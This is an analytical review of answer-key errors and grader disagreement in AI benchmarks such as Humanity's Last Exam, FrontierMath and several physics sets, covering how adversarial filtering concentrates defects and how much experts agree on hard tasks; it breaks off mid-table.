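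Outsiders cannot repeat this audit, because all but twelve of the problems are private. The changelog gives only totals, so it is unclear how many corrections changed an answer and how many changed the wording of a question. However, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later scored 87 percent on Tiers 1 to 3 of the second version and 88 percent on Tier 4. A model would rarely match a wrong key by accident when the answer is a long number, so wrong keys probably make up no more than about 13 percent of the remaining problems. This estimate would miss any key that the reviewers changed to a wrong answer because the models had given the same wrong answer.

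### What counts as a wrong answer

Three teams have counted errors in HLE. The lowest result is 15 percent, and the highest could be misread as an error rate of 73 percent. The results differ mostly because the teams defined errors differently.

The earliest count came from FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse had its agent Crow look for evidence on the answers to the exam's 321 chemistry and biology questions that need no image, and also brought in independent specialists. Peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted around 30 percent of the official answers and supported around 50 percent, while the remaining 20 percent depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted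 share at 29 percent, or about 93 questions, and reports that FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions.

Published literature is a reasonable but imperfect standard. A paper may describe a slightly different species, compound or temperature from the one in the question, and an agent that searches for conflicts may report one where a specialist would see none. FutureHouse also stood to gain from the audit, which advertised its agent. On the other hand, the five-minute limit on HLE's reviewers made errors likely.

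The HLE organisers responded with their own check. In a revised version of their preprint, Phan and colleagues put the error rate at 18 percent for this part of the exam and 15.4 percent for the public questions as a whole. They add that the 18 percent would rise to 25 percent if one dissenting reviewer were enough to count a question as faulty. For 321 questions, those two rates give 58 and 80 faulty questions, compared with FutureHouse's 93. The number of reviewers who must object therefore accounts for about two thirds of the difference between the two teams' results.

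The better rule depends on the purpose. To build a clean test, one can drop any question to which a single specialist objects, since losing a few good questions does little harm. Someone estimating how many answers are false should be more careful, because a lone dissenter is sometimes mistaken. But in a narrow subject the dissenter may also be the only reviewer who knows the material, and under a majority rule the others then outvote the one person who is right.

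*HLE-Verified*, by a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, covers all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and the contributor's written solution. Several frontier models also made eight attempts at each question, to show where their answers consistently differed from the key. Alibaba's own experts then made the final decision. They kept a question unchanged only if they found no fault in it or its answer and no serious ambiguity, and 668 questions (27 percent) met that standard.

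Two groups of experts independently proposed repairs for questions that looked fixable, and another expert chose between the proposals or combined them. Each repair had to preserve what the question was meant to test. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689, or 28 percent of the exam, remain "uncertain" because the reviewers disagreed, lacked the right expertise, or could not settle the question without extra assumptions.

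The 73 percent figure overstates how much of HLE is wrong, because the team also revised faulty solutions whose final answers were correct, and those solutions don't affect a model's score. Many repairs were to notation. In computer science, 95 percent of the defects in question statements were formatting problems that distorted the meaning.

The paper's scores can be used to estimate how many revisions could change a mark. The paper reports each model's gain on all text-only questions and its gain on those whose question or answer had changed. If nothing else moved the scores, the overall gain equals the gain on the changed questions multiplied by their share of all text-only questions. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 points on the changed questions, which implies a share of 26 percent. The gains of four of the other six models in the comparison also imply 26 percent, and those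 of the remaining two imply 24 and 29 percent. So about a quarter of the text-only questions seem to have had a fault that could change a mark, and roughly four in ten revisions changed only the written solution.

The Alibaba team's results for biology and medicine can be roughly compared with FutureHouse's. Among the questions in this field that did not pass unchanged, the Alibaba team judged 38 percent of the answers invalid. Assuming that 73 percent of the field's questions did not pass unchanged, as in HLE overall, about 28 percent of all its answers were invalid, very close to FutureHouse's 29 percent. Both teams combined specialists with AI models, so they could have made some of the same mistakes. Still, the two results make the organisers' 18 percent look more like a low estimate than a central one.

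An expert's knowledge of practical details can lead to a wrong answer key, as in a computer science question about speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A draft model proposes each token, and the target model accepts it with probability min(1, P_target/P_draft), where P_target and P_draft are the probabilities the two models assign to that token. The question asks for the acceptance rate when the two models are the same. The contributor answered slightly less than 1, because graphics processors run the two computations differently and the results can differ by a tiny amount. The Alibaba team changed the answer to exactly 1, because the two probabilities are equal in theory. An engineer might still defend the original answer, since the question didn't say whether it was about the algorithm or the hardware.

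Alibaba had a possible interest in the result because one of its Qwen models appears in the comparison. There is no sign that it gave its own model an advantage. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points from the revisions, less than the average gain of 9.0.

### Checking the questions that a model failed

The physics audit of September 2026 covers the most benchmarks. Ansari and colleagues, most of them at Yale University, recruited faculty and graduate researchers to review questions from six benchmarks. For each question, a reviewer decided whether the model had made a mistake, the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer, or the question or its answer key was defective.

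PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics consist largely of existing exercises and exam problems. Specialists wrote original questions for CritPt, CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and the physics part of HLE. Reviewers had limited time, so on four of the six benchmarks they looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed.

| Benchmark | Questions that reviewers checked | Defective | Share defective |
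|---|---|---|---|
| CMT-Benchmark | all 50 | 30 | 60% |
| HLE physics (text only) | 98 failed, out of 202 | 86 | at least 43% |
| CritPt | 56 of 70, whether failed or not | 21 | 38% of those checked |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 failed, out of 100 | 26 | at least 26% |
| UGPhysics | 22 failed, out of 100 | 18 | at least 18% |
| PHYBench | 56 failed, out of 100 | 13 | at least 13% |

GPT-5.6-Sol failed 250 questions across the four benchmarks with partial checks. The reviewers attributed 143 of these failures to a defective question or answer key, 95 to the grader, and 12 (about 5 percent) to the model.

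Checking only the questions a model failed undercounts defective questions, because a model can pass a defective question by guessing what its author meant. It also inflates the corrected scores, because the reviewers discarded only questions the model had failed.

GPT-5.6-Sol at first scored 47.3 percent on the 202 HLE physics questions, averaged over four attempts, or about 95.5 correct answers. Its reported score after correction is 78.7 percent. Discarding the 86 defective questions can account for the entire increase, because if the model had earned nothing on them, the same 95.5 correct answers would give it 82 percent on the remaining 116.

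Discarding those questions was still right if they were really defective, but the questions the model passed were not checked in the same way. If 10 of those were also defective, removing them would lower the corrected score from 78.7 to 76.6 percent. Removing 30 would lower it to 71 percent. The conclusion that HLE understated the model's ability in physics would hold in either case, but the exact score is less certain.

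The reviewers were doctoral students, and they saw an AI-written preliminary review of each question, which may have influenced them. They also found some cases hard to classify. Two of them independently reviewed 196 of the 250 failures and disagreed on 56 (29 percent), which a third reviewer settled. In most of these disputes, one reviewer blamed a defective question and the other a faulty grader, so neither blamed the model. Even if none of the 24 disputed questions in HLE physics were defective, at least 62 of the 202 questions (31 percent) would be.

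For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the reviewers examined questions whether or not the model had failed them, so those counts do not have the same bias. But only one specialist reviewed each question, so the counts depend on individual judgement. The specialists sketched their own approach before reading the reference solution, a sensible precaution that the early reviewers of other benchmarks may not have taken. They could also use AI tools if they verified the results themselves.

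The CritPt result has some independent support. Ansari and colleagues found 21 defective questions in CritPt, and they note that Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problem statements for a separate test.

### How filtering concentrates errors

Adversarial filtering can produce an exam with many wrong answers in its key even if the specialists who wrote it rarely make mistakes, because nearly every question with a wrong key passes the filter.

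Suppose specialists submit 100 questions, of which 10 have a wrong key. The models fail all 10, along with 20 percent of the 90 sound questions, or 18. The filter keeps the 28 questions the models fail, and 10 of them, or 36 percent, are bad. If the models improve and fail only 5 percent of the sound questions, the filter keeps an average of 4.5 sound questions and the same 10 bad ones. The share of bad questions rises to 69 percent, even though the specialists were just as careful.

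In general, if a share p of submitted questions is defective and the models fail a share f of the sound ones, the defective share after filtering is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Share of sound questions that the models fail | Defective after filtering, if 10% were at first | Defective after filtering, if 2% were at first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 4% |
| 20% | 36% | 9% |
| 10% | 53% | 17% |
| 5% | 69% | 29% |
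| 2% | 85% | 51% |

The formula also works backwards. About 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts to write HLE questions produced questions that the models failed to answer correctly. If a quarter of those 13,000 were defective, that would be 3,250 questions, or less than 5 percent of all attempts. HLE's contributors could therefore have been right more than 95 percent of the time and still have ended up with one bad question in four, assuming that later human reviews removed good and bad questions at the same rate.

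Real filters are somewhat less harmful than this. Models do not fail every defective question, especially when the key is correct under the most natural reading, and some contributors catch their own mistakes before submitting.

The same arithmetic explains why a strong model's failures help identify defective questions. In the physics part of HLE, GPT-5.6-Sol failed, or appeared to fail, only 12 (10 percent) of the 116 questions that the reviewers considered sound, so defective questions made up 88 percent of its failures. A weaker model would fail many more sound questions, making the defective ones harder to find among its failures.

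If filtering let in easy questions with wrong keys, models should do well on those questions after someone repairs them. The scores in *HLE-Verified* fit this prediction. The last two columns of the table cover only the questions whose statement or answer the team changed:

| Model | HLE, original | HLE, after revision | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
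| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

All seven models score higher on the repaired questions than on the revised exam as a whole. The difference is 14 points for Grok 4.1, the weakest of them, and less than one point for Gemini 3 Pro. Before the repairs, every model did worst on these questions.

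This pattern has other possible explanations. The revised exam still includes the 689 uncertain questions, some of which must have wrong keys that hold the overall scores down. The repair teams also used models' answers as supporting evidence, which could have biased some new keys towards the answers models tend to give. But that bias would have to be very large to raise DeepSeek V3.2's score from 8 to 47 percent.

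Filtering is one source of defects, and copying problems from existing material is probably another. UGPhysics takes undergraduate problems from existing material, and at least 18 percent of the sampled questions were defective. One PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron took to travel from its source to a detector and lists three possible answers, but gives no distance, speed or energy. Somebody presumably left out that information when copying the problem.

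FrontierMath also doesn't clearly show that adversarial filtering leads to more errors. Its Tier 4 authors received their fee for problems that o4-mini could not solve, a form of adversarial filtering, yet Tier 4 had no more errors than the easier tiers. The authors may have checked these problems more carefully, or the sample may be too small to show an effect. Long calculations are also prone to mistakes whether or not the problems are filtered.

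### Scores rose, but rankings mostly held

Defective questions lower the highest score a model can get. If correct answers are marked wrong on 42 percent of a benchmark's questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores 58 percent. When the best models stop improving at that score, people may conclude that the models have reached the limit of their ability. Epoch AI found that models scored higher across the board on the corrected version of FrontierMath. Claude Fable 5 scored 87 and 88 percent on it, which leaves little room for further improvement.

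Among the specialist-written physics benchmarks, CritPt's score changed the most. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 32.3 percent in tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and includes CritPt in its widely used index. After the Yale corrections, it scored 87.5 percent. The repaired questions account for little of the difference, since the model scored 82.6 percent on the 56 unrepaired questions when the Yale team graded it against the team's own solutions.

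The official answers to CritPt are secret, so the team could not tell how much of the remaining gap came from wrong keys and how much from a strict grader. The gap is too large to come from the 14 questions the team did not review. Even if GPT-5.6-Sol had failed all 14 in the original test, its score on the other 56 would have been only 40 percent. That would still leave a 42-point difference between the two gradings of those 56 questions, which must come mainly from the answer keys or how the graders applied them. The Yale solutions could also be wrong in the model's favour, but that would require a great many mistakes by specialists working in their own subfields.

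The audit raises the estimate of how well models answer the benchmarks' closed questions, which have definite answers, but a high corrected score does not mean the model can do a physicist's job. The same researchers applied GPT-based agents to several open problems in theoretical physics and could not fully solve any of them.

Errors in HLE also distorted its measure of calibration error, the mismatch between a model's stated confidence in its answers and how often they are correct. When the key is wrong, a model that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident. After the revisions in *HLE-Verified*, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 to 36 on the whole exam and from 63 to 28 on the changed questions. Some of the apparent overconfidence on HLE therefore came from errors in the exam.

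The errors affected models' rankings less than their scores. A question that no model can get right lowers every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the order. Epoch AI reports similar rankings on both versions of FrontierMath. The seven models in the table above also kept their order on HLE as a whole, except that the revision separated two that had been tied. CritPt's ranking of six models did not change either. The errors would therefore have made little difference to a developer choosing between models, but would have badly misled someone judging how far models were from expert level.

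The gaps between models did change. GPT-5.2 trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 7 points on the original HLE and by 5 after the revisions. On CritPt, the gap between GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 15 points to 33. Fixing an easy question tends to narrow the gap, because nearly all models can then answer it. But fixing a difficult question can reveal a lead that the errors had hidden.

The clearest reversal occurred on PHYBench, mostly because of grading errors rather than wrong keys. The benchmark's grading program compares the written form of two expressions. In one question the correct tension in a rope is √6P/18, where P is the weight of a ball. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), which is equal, and received zero. The reviewers found 40 such grading errors among its 56 failures. Before correction, the model was last of three with 26.5 percent, behind Claude Fable 5 with 39.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro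 with 46.5. Removing the 13 defective questions would have raised its score to about 30 percent at most. With a model judge that recognises equivalent expressions, it came first with 90.2 percent, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 89.9, a difference of a quarter of one question.

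## Do experts agree less as the tasks get harder?

A real test of whether experts agree less on harder tasks has to measure difficulty without relying on their agreement, and few studies have done that. The physicists in the Yale audit sometimes disagreed about why a model had failed a question, and it seems natural to expect more such disagreement near the limit of a field. Esposito and Zhang argue for this link but offer no data. They also list contested answers among the features that make a benchmark item hard, which makes the link partly true by definition.

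### GPQA and its Diamond subset

GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions, was an early attempt to measure expert agreement on hard questions. Specialists answered questions that others in their field had written, and their answers matched the writers' 65 percent of the time. When the GPQA team reviewed the mismatches, they found that in a quarter of them the specialist had admitted or described a mistake of their own. Counting these cases as agreement raises the rate to 74 percent.

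The other 26 percent could come from wrong answer keys, vague wording, or specialists who did not know that part of their field. GPQA also did not give the same people an easier set of questions, so there is no baseline to compare the 74 percent with.

GPQA's Diamond subset cannot show whether experts agree less on harder questions, because the GPQA team chose its 198 questions for expert agreement, allowing only for demonstrable mistakes. Agreement is therefore close to 100 percent. Diamond does show that experts can agree on questions that non-experts find hard, since at most one of three non-experts answered each one correctly.

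Models now answer nearly all of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly. Vals AI's leaderboard *GPQA Diamond* (2026), now archived because of saturation, ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro first, with 95.45 percent (189 of 198 questions), and GPT-5.6-Sol second, with 95.2 percent. Scores this high suggest that few of the answer keys are wrong, although a model can also match a faulty key if the writer's mistake is predictable. For example, one GPQA question on quantum physics has muddled wording and a wrong coefficient in its correct option, but a physicist could still work out which option the writer meant.

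### Agreement on open-ended work

Most professional work has no answer key, so experts have to judge whole answers. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, physicians decided whether a model's reply to a health question met a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, each combining one question, one reply and one criterion, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the cases.

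The physicians passed 77 percent of the replies overall. Two physicians who passed replies at random at that rate would disagree on 35 percent of them, which puts kappa (agreement corrected for chance) at roughly 0.37. HealthBench reports a lower range for agreement between physicians, 55 to 75 percent, probably because its measure gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, from nursing to real estate. Professionals compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Agreement between two graders counts as 1 if they give the same verdict, 0.5 if only one of them calls a tie, and 0 if they prefer opposite sides. Agreement averaged 70.8 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from two people flipping coins.

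Graders agreed more about weaker models, whose work they could more easily tell apart from a human's. Part of this effect follows from the models' win rates alone. GPT-4o's work beat the human's in 12.5 percent of comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who each chose the model's work at random 12.5 percent of the time would agree on 78 percent of comparisons. At GPT-5's win rate of 39 percent, they would agree on only 52 percent. So agreement tends to fall as models approach the human standard, even if the tasks and graders stay the same.

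Agreement was lower still in *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 413 questions about European business decisions. Two business experts graded every answer from six models. They marked a checklist of specific requirements, scored five broader qualities such as reasoning and communication from 1 to 5, and ranked the answers by preference. The correlation between two experts' marks was 0.52 for the checklist and 0.29 for the broader qualities, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For the preference rankings, Kendall's tau was 0.34. Tau is the share of pairs of answers that two people put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, two experts therefore agreed on which of two answers was better about 67 percent of the time.

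Disagreement this large can obscure the effect a small study is trying to measure. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models plan biomedical research better with a package of written procedures and analysis tools published by the researchers' own company. Each model planned a way to predict which lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. Two experts rated the 21 plans on a seven-point scale without knowing which models had used the package. Plans made with it scored 0.39 points higher on average, but the two experts' ratings of the same plan differed by an average of 0.67 points.

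Experts can disagree by more than the size of an effect without hiding it, because their individual errors partly cancel out in an average. The small number of plans is a bigger problem. The difference of 0.39 points is 0.73 standard deviations, and a study needs about 30 plans in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, but this one had 9 in one group and 12 in the other. The plans may also have been too similar in quality for anyone to rank them consistently, which would help explain why the intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement, was slightly negative (−0.15).

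None of these four results shows whether experts agree less on harder tasks, because none compares easier and harder tasks. GDPval's tasks have difficulty ratings from 1 to 5, and EuroExec sorts its questions into three tiers, so their data might show whether agreement falls.

### Omni-MATH-2 used machine judges

*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) reports disagreement by difficulty for one AI benchmark, Omni-MATH-2. This is the paper's corrected version of Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics problems in four difficulty tiers. Two judges marked five models' answers to 4,181 of its problems. For three models, the gap between the judges' scores widened with every tier, and the widest gap grew from 3.3 percentage points on the easiest problems to 12.0 on the hardest. For the other two, the gap never exceeded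 4 points and changed direction across the tiers.

Both judges were AI models: Omni-Judge, which came with the original benchmark, and GPT-5 mini. Two mathematicians examined 100 of GPT-5's answers on which the judges had disagreed, and set aside 14 because the problem or its reference answer was faulty. Omni-Judge was wrong on 96.4 percent of the rest, mostly because it could not determine whether two expressions were equivalent. In one case it rejected a correct formula because it contained a rounding symbol that the reference answer did not.

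The growing gap therefore probably comes from one weak judge that falls further behind as answers become harder to compare. Human experts might show a similar pattern if some are much weaker than others, but the experiment did not test that.

### Experts at several levels of difficulty

The most direct evidence comes from outside AI. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) compared the decisions of 72 fingerprint examiners on pairs of prints. For each pair, the examiner decided that the prints came from the same finger, that they came from different fingers, or that no conclusion was possible. Seven months later, each examiner judged 25 of the same pairs again without being told they were repeats. The examiners repeated their decision on 90 percent of pairs from the same finger and 86 percent of pairs from different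 fingers.

The examiners also rated how difficult the comparisons were. They agreed with each other notably less on pairs they rated difficult than on those they rated easy or moderate, and were less consistent with their own earlier decisions. One expert judging a hard case twice might give two answers, so some of the disagreement on hard cases doesn't come from differences between experts. Most of the disagreement was over borderline pairs, where examiners differed on whether the prints held enough information for a conclusion. Relying on the examiners' own difficulty ratings is a weakness of the study, because an examiner who is unsure of a decision will probably call it difficult.

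Agreement declines similarly in pathology. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' diagnoses agreed 75 percent of the time overall but only 48 percent of the time for atypia, a borderline condition in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. In another study they cite, pathologists who saw the same atypia slide twice repeated their diagnosis only 53 percent of the time.

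Specialists also disagree on these borderline cases, and discussion resolves only some of the disagreement. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 expert breast pathologists from Britain and Ireland looked for atypia in ten difficult cases. They agreed 64 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.22, and were unanimous on two cases. After two meetings, those still taking part were unanimous on four of the ten. In one case the vote went from 10–3 in favour of atypia to 6–3 against, so at least three pathologists changed their minds.

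Case-by-case figures like these can lead to circular reasoning. In *The consistency of neuropathological diagnoses in patients undergoing surgery for suspected recurrence*, 48 pathologists diagnosed the same 13 brain tumour cases. The share who chose the most common diagnosis ranged from 36 to 98 percent across the cases. The only evidence that the 36 percent case was hard is that the pathologists disagreed on it, so its difficulty can't be used to explain their disagreement. Difficulty and disagreement can also be only weakly related. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019), a study of people labelling medical abstracts, found a correlation of about 0.3 between its measure of difficulty and the agreement among workers.

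*TCMQA* (Huang, Lin and Lin, 2026), an AI benchmark, covers five levels of difficulty within one profession, but it measures experts' accuracy rather than their agreement. In it, 101 licensed practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine answered questions from licensing exams and rated how hard they found each one. Nearly all the questions had five options and one correct answer. The last column of the table shows the calculated rate at which two practitioners would choose the same option at each level if their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the four wrong options. For an accuracy of p, that rate is p² + (1 − p)²/4.

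| Difficulty rating | Correct answers | Median time | Calculated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 74.7% | 20.3 s | 57% |
| 2 | 69.7% | 24.5 s | 51% |
| 3 | 59.2% | 24.9 s | 39% |
| 4 | 49.3% | 24.0 s | 31% |
| 5 (hardest) | 40.4% | 23.6 s | 25% |

At the hardest level, the calculated agreement is not far above the 20 percent that guessing would give. The true figure could be much higher, because practitioners who learned the same material may choose the same wrong option. The practitioners also spent no longer on the hardest questions than on moderate ones. With more time, they might have answered more of the hardest ones correctly, and the decline might have been smaller.

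Most of the 29 models in the study, all fairly small, had nearly the same accuracy across the practitioners' difficulty levels. A question that is hard for people is therefore not necessarily hard for a model. This makes it a problem to use EuroExec's tiers to study experts, because the tiers depend on how many checklist requirements Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to meet.

### Difficulty or subjectivity?

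Hard tasks often also require more subjective judgements, so experts could disagree because of the difficulty or the subjectivity. One way to separate the two is to have the same experts make several kinds of judgement about the same material. *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026) did this with three experts, who each read 24 papers, identified each paper's research design and assessed how credibly the paper applied it. In *IMProofBench* (2025), several mathematicians graded the same AI-written answers to 18 research-level problems. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged human and AI reviewers' comments on papers from *Nature* and related journals. EuroExec's checklist and its broader scores allow the same kind of comparison.

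| Study | More factual judgement | More subjective judgement |
|---|---|---|
| *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* | Which design the paper uses: alpha 0.92 | How credibly the paper applies it: alpha 0.75 |
| *IMProofBench* | Is the final result correct? 93.7% agreement | Is the logic wrong? 66.7% agreement |
| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | Is the comment correct? 85.8% agreement | How significant is it? 59.9% agreement |
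| EuroExec | Checklist: correlation 0.52 | Broader qualities: correlation 0.29 |

(Alpha, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.)

In every row, agreement falls even though the material is no harder. Part of the fall in the third row comes from the number of options. The scientists chose between two verdicts on correctness and three on significance, and people agree by chance less often when they have more options. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about the same for both, at 0.28 and 0.31. The two causes are also hard to separate completely, because judging whether a method is credible takes more skill than naming it.

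Experts can agree almost perfectly on complex work if the criteria are factual. *MKA* (2026) tests AI agents on long professional tasks. The team selected mainly factual, quantitative and structural criteria for human raters to check, and three raters gave the same verdict on 99.7 percent of them. But experts differ about which facts matter. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts who independently wrote rubrics for the same business case listed 10.7 criteria on average, and two experts' lists typically differed in length by 3.6 criteria. When human graders independently scored the same answers, fewer than half of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other.

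### Vague questions and missing information

HealthBench offers the best evidence that disagreement can come from the questions rather than from the state of medical knowledge. In a separate process, physicians had labelled some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Some left out information or had ambiguous wording, which a better question could fix. Others involved real medical uncertainty that no rewording could remove. Borgohain and Mariathas compared the two:

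| Uncertainty in the question | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

The figure in the second row is not much higher than the one in the first, as it should be if experts disagreed mainly because medicine itself is unsettled. This may be because some criteria are about whether the reply admits the uncertainty, and physicians could agree on that even if they would choose different treatments. In line with this, they disagreed least often (19.2 percent) on criteria about hedging and most often (30 percent) on criteria about whether the model should have asked for more context.

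However, better questions would remove only a little of the disagreement, because these labels explain about 3 percent of its variation. Medical specialty made little difference, and the physicians were about equally strict. Most of the disagreement depended on the specific combination of reply and criterion. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, gives some idea of these cases. Its physicians often disagreed about plausible replies that left something important implicit, such as when a patient should go to an emergency department.

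HealthBench also has few graders per case. Of its cases, 94 percent had exactly two physician graders each, so most disagreements are one against one. Such a split could mean that one physician made a mistake or that the profession is evenly divided, and only more graders could show which.

Time pressure could have a similar effect. The experts in EuroExec took about five hours to grade six answers of roughly 7,500 words each. Even if they spent all that time reading, they had to read about 150 words a minute, so they can't have checked many details.

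### When nearly all the answers are good

A low kappa can also come from a lopsided mix of verdicts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, two scientists judging the same human-written review comment agreed 84.7 percent of the time on whether it was correct, but kappa was only 0.12. For AI-written comments, they agreed 87.6 percent of the time, and kappa was 0.47. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided verdicts, was 0.81 for human-written comments and 0.84 for AI-written ones, and both values count as almost perfect agreement.

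The low kappa is still informative. If both scientists rejected comments at about the same rate, the figures imply that each considered about 10 percent of the human-written comments wrong, but both rejected the same comment only 2 percent of the time. For the AI-written comments, each rejected about 13 or 14 percent, and both rejected about 7 percent. So the scientists agreed much more on which AI comments were wrong than on which human ones were, although raw agreement was nearly the same for both groups. This difference matters to an evaluator looking for a strong model's rare mistakes, and AC1 mostly hides it.

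In other cases, the lopsided mix of ratings explains little of the low kappa. For *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), five doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers decided which mathematical problems in wireless engineering were good enough to keep. They agreed 64.1 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.16, and voted to keep 69 percent of the problems. With the same agreement and an even split between keeping and rejecting, kappa would have been only 0.28.

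Agreement also depends on how similar the models are in quality. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports that experts agreed much more when comparing three systems of clearly different quality than when comparing six that included several of similar quality. If the best models become closer in quality, experts will disagree more about which is best, even on easy tasks.

### Noisy marks and stable rankings

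The ranking of models can be reliable even when individual marks are not. Suppose one model is truly better than another by 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and the random error in each mark has a standard deviation of 1 point. On a single question, the better model gets the higher mark only about 56 percent of the time. It has the higher average about 74 percent of the time over 20 questions, and 99.8 percent of the time over 400.

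EuroExec's experts often disagreed about single answers, but Arnal and colleagues calculate that about 100 questions would have been enough to separate each model from the next in the ranking. The ten strictest and the ten most lenient experts also ranked the models in nearly the same order, although the strict group could not separate the top two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Using several graders per answer also helps. In *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, the scores of individual model judges and individual human raters correlated at about 0.65, but the average scores of three judges and three humans correlated at 0.78.

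A grader's strictness has little effect on how models rank if the same grader marks every model. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) had five AI models judge the answers in a reasoning benchmark. The judges' average scores differed by up to 8.2 percentage points, but their rankings of 53 model configurations were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996. If a strict grader marked one model and a lenient grader marked another, a difference that large could easily reverse their order.

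Averaging also fails when the errors favour particular models. In the Omni-MATH-2 experiment, replacing Omni-Judge with GPT-5 mini moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place. Adding more questions would not have corrected the ranking, because Omni-Judge would have kept making the same kind of mistake about the same models' answers. An overall score can also hide errors that cancel out. The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, about 8 percent, but gave it nearly the same score.

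HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 26 percent of the cases about emergency referrals. A developer can still use their verdicts to tell which of two models handles emergencies better, but one physician's verdict is weak evidence that a particular reply was safe.

### How strong is the case for a decline?

Fingerprint examiners and pathologists agree less on difficult cases, and the same probably holds for experts who evaluate AI. The size of the effect on frontier tasks is unknown, because nobody seems to have run a comparable test. The low agreement in GDPval and EuroExec could come mostly from subjective criteria, rushed grading or answers of similar quality, rather than from difficulty. FrontierMath's research-level problems did not have more errors than its easier ones. This is a reason to doubt that expert judgement always gets worse as problems get harder, although the finding is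 about errors, not disagreement between experts.

A direct test would not be especially expensive. An organiser could take 150 tasks from one field, 50 at each of three difficulty levels, defined by how long specialists need to solve the tasks. Five experts could then all mark the same answer to each task, using the same factual criteria and with no time limit. If each answer took an hour to mark, the test would take 750 hours, less than a fifth of the hours EuroExec used, and cost about $67,500 at $90 an hour. The main obstacle would be finding five qualified graders for the hardest level, since some subfields may not have that many.

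## Do experts share the same blind spots?

Five graders who agree on an answer may all have learned the same mistake. Adding a grader helps only if that person sometimes gets right what the others get wrong, so a panel's value depends on how much its members' errors overlap as well as on its size.

### How many independent opinions is a panel worth?

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem that supports the idea that a group judges better than its members. It applies to a majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. If every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. Three experts who are each right 70 percent of the time produce a correct majority 78 percent of the time, and nine do so 90 percent of the time.

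According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), people who never influence each other can still make correlated errors, because they share evidence, a language, concepts and methods.

Suppose a fifth of the questions in a field contain a trap. Each expert gets 80 percent of the ordinary questions right but only 30 percent of the trap questions, which still averages 70 percent. A majority of nine is now right about 80 percent of the time instead of 90, and a panel of a hundred does no better. Adding members makes the panel worse on the trap questions, lowering its accuracy from 30 percent with one expert to 10 percent with a majority of nine.

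A short formula gives the number of independent experts to which a panel is equivalent. Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity, such as the quality of an answer. Their errors have equal variance, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Averaging the n estimates multiplies the variance of one expert's error by (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, whereas averaging m independent estimates would multiply it by 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

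m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 3 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
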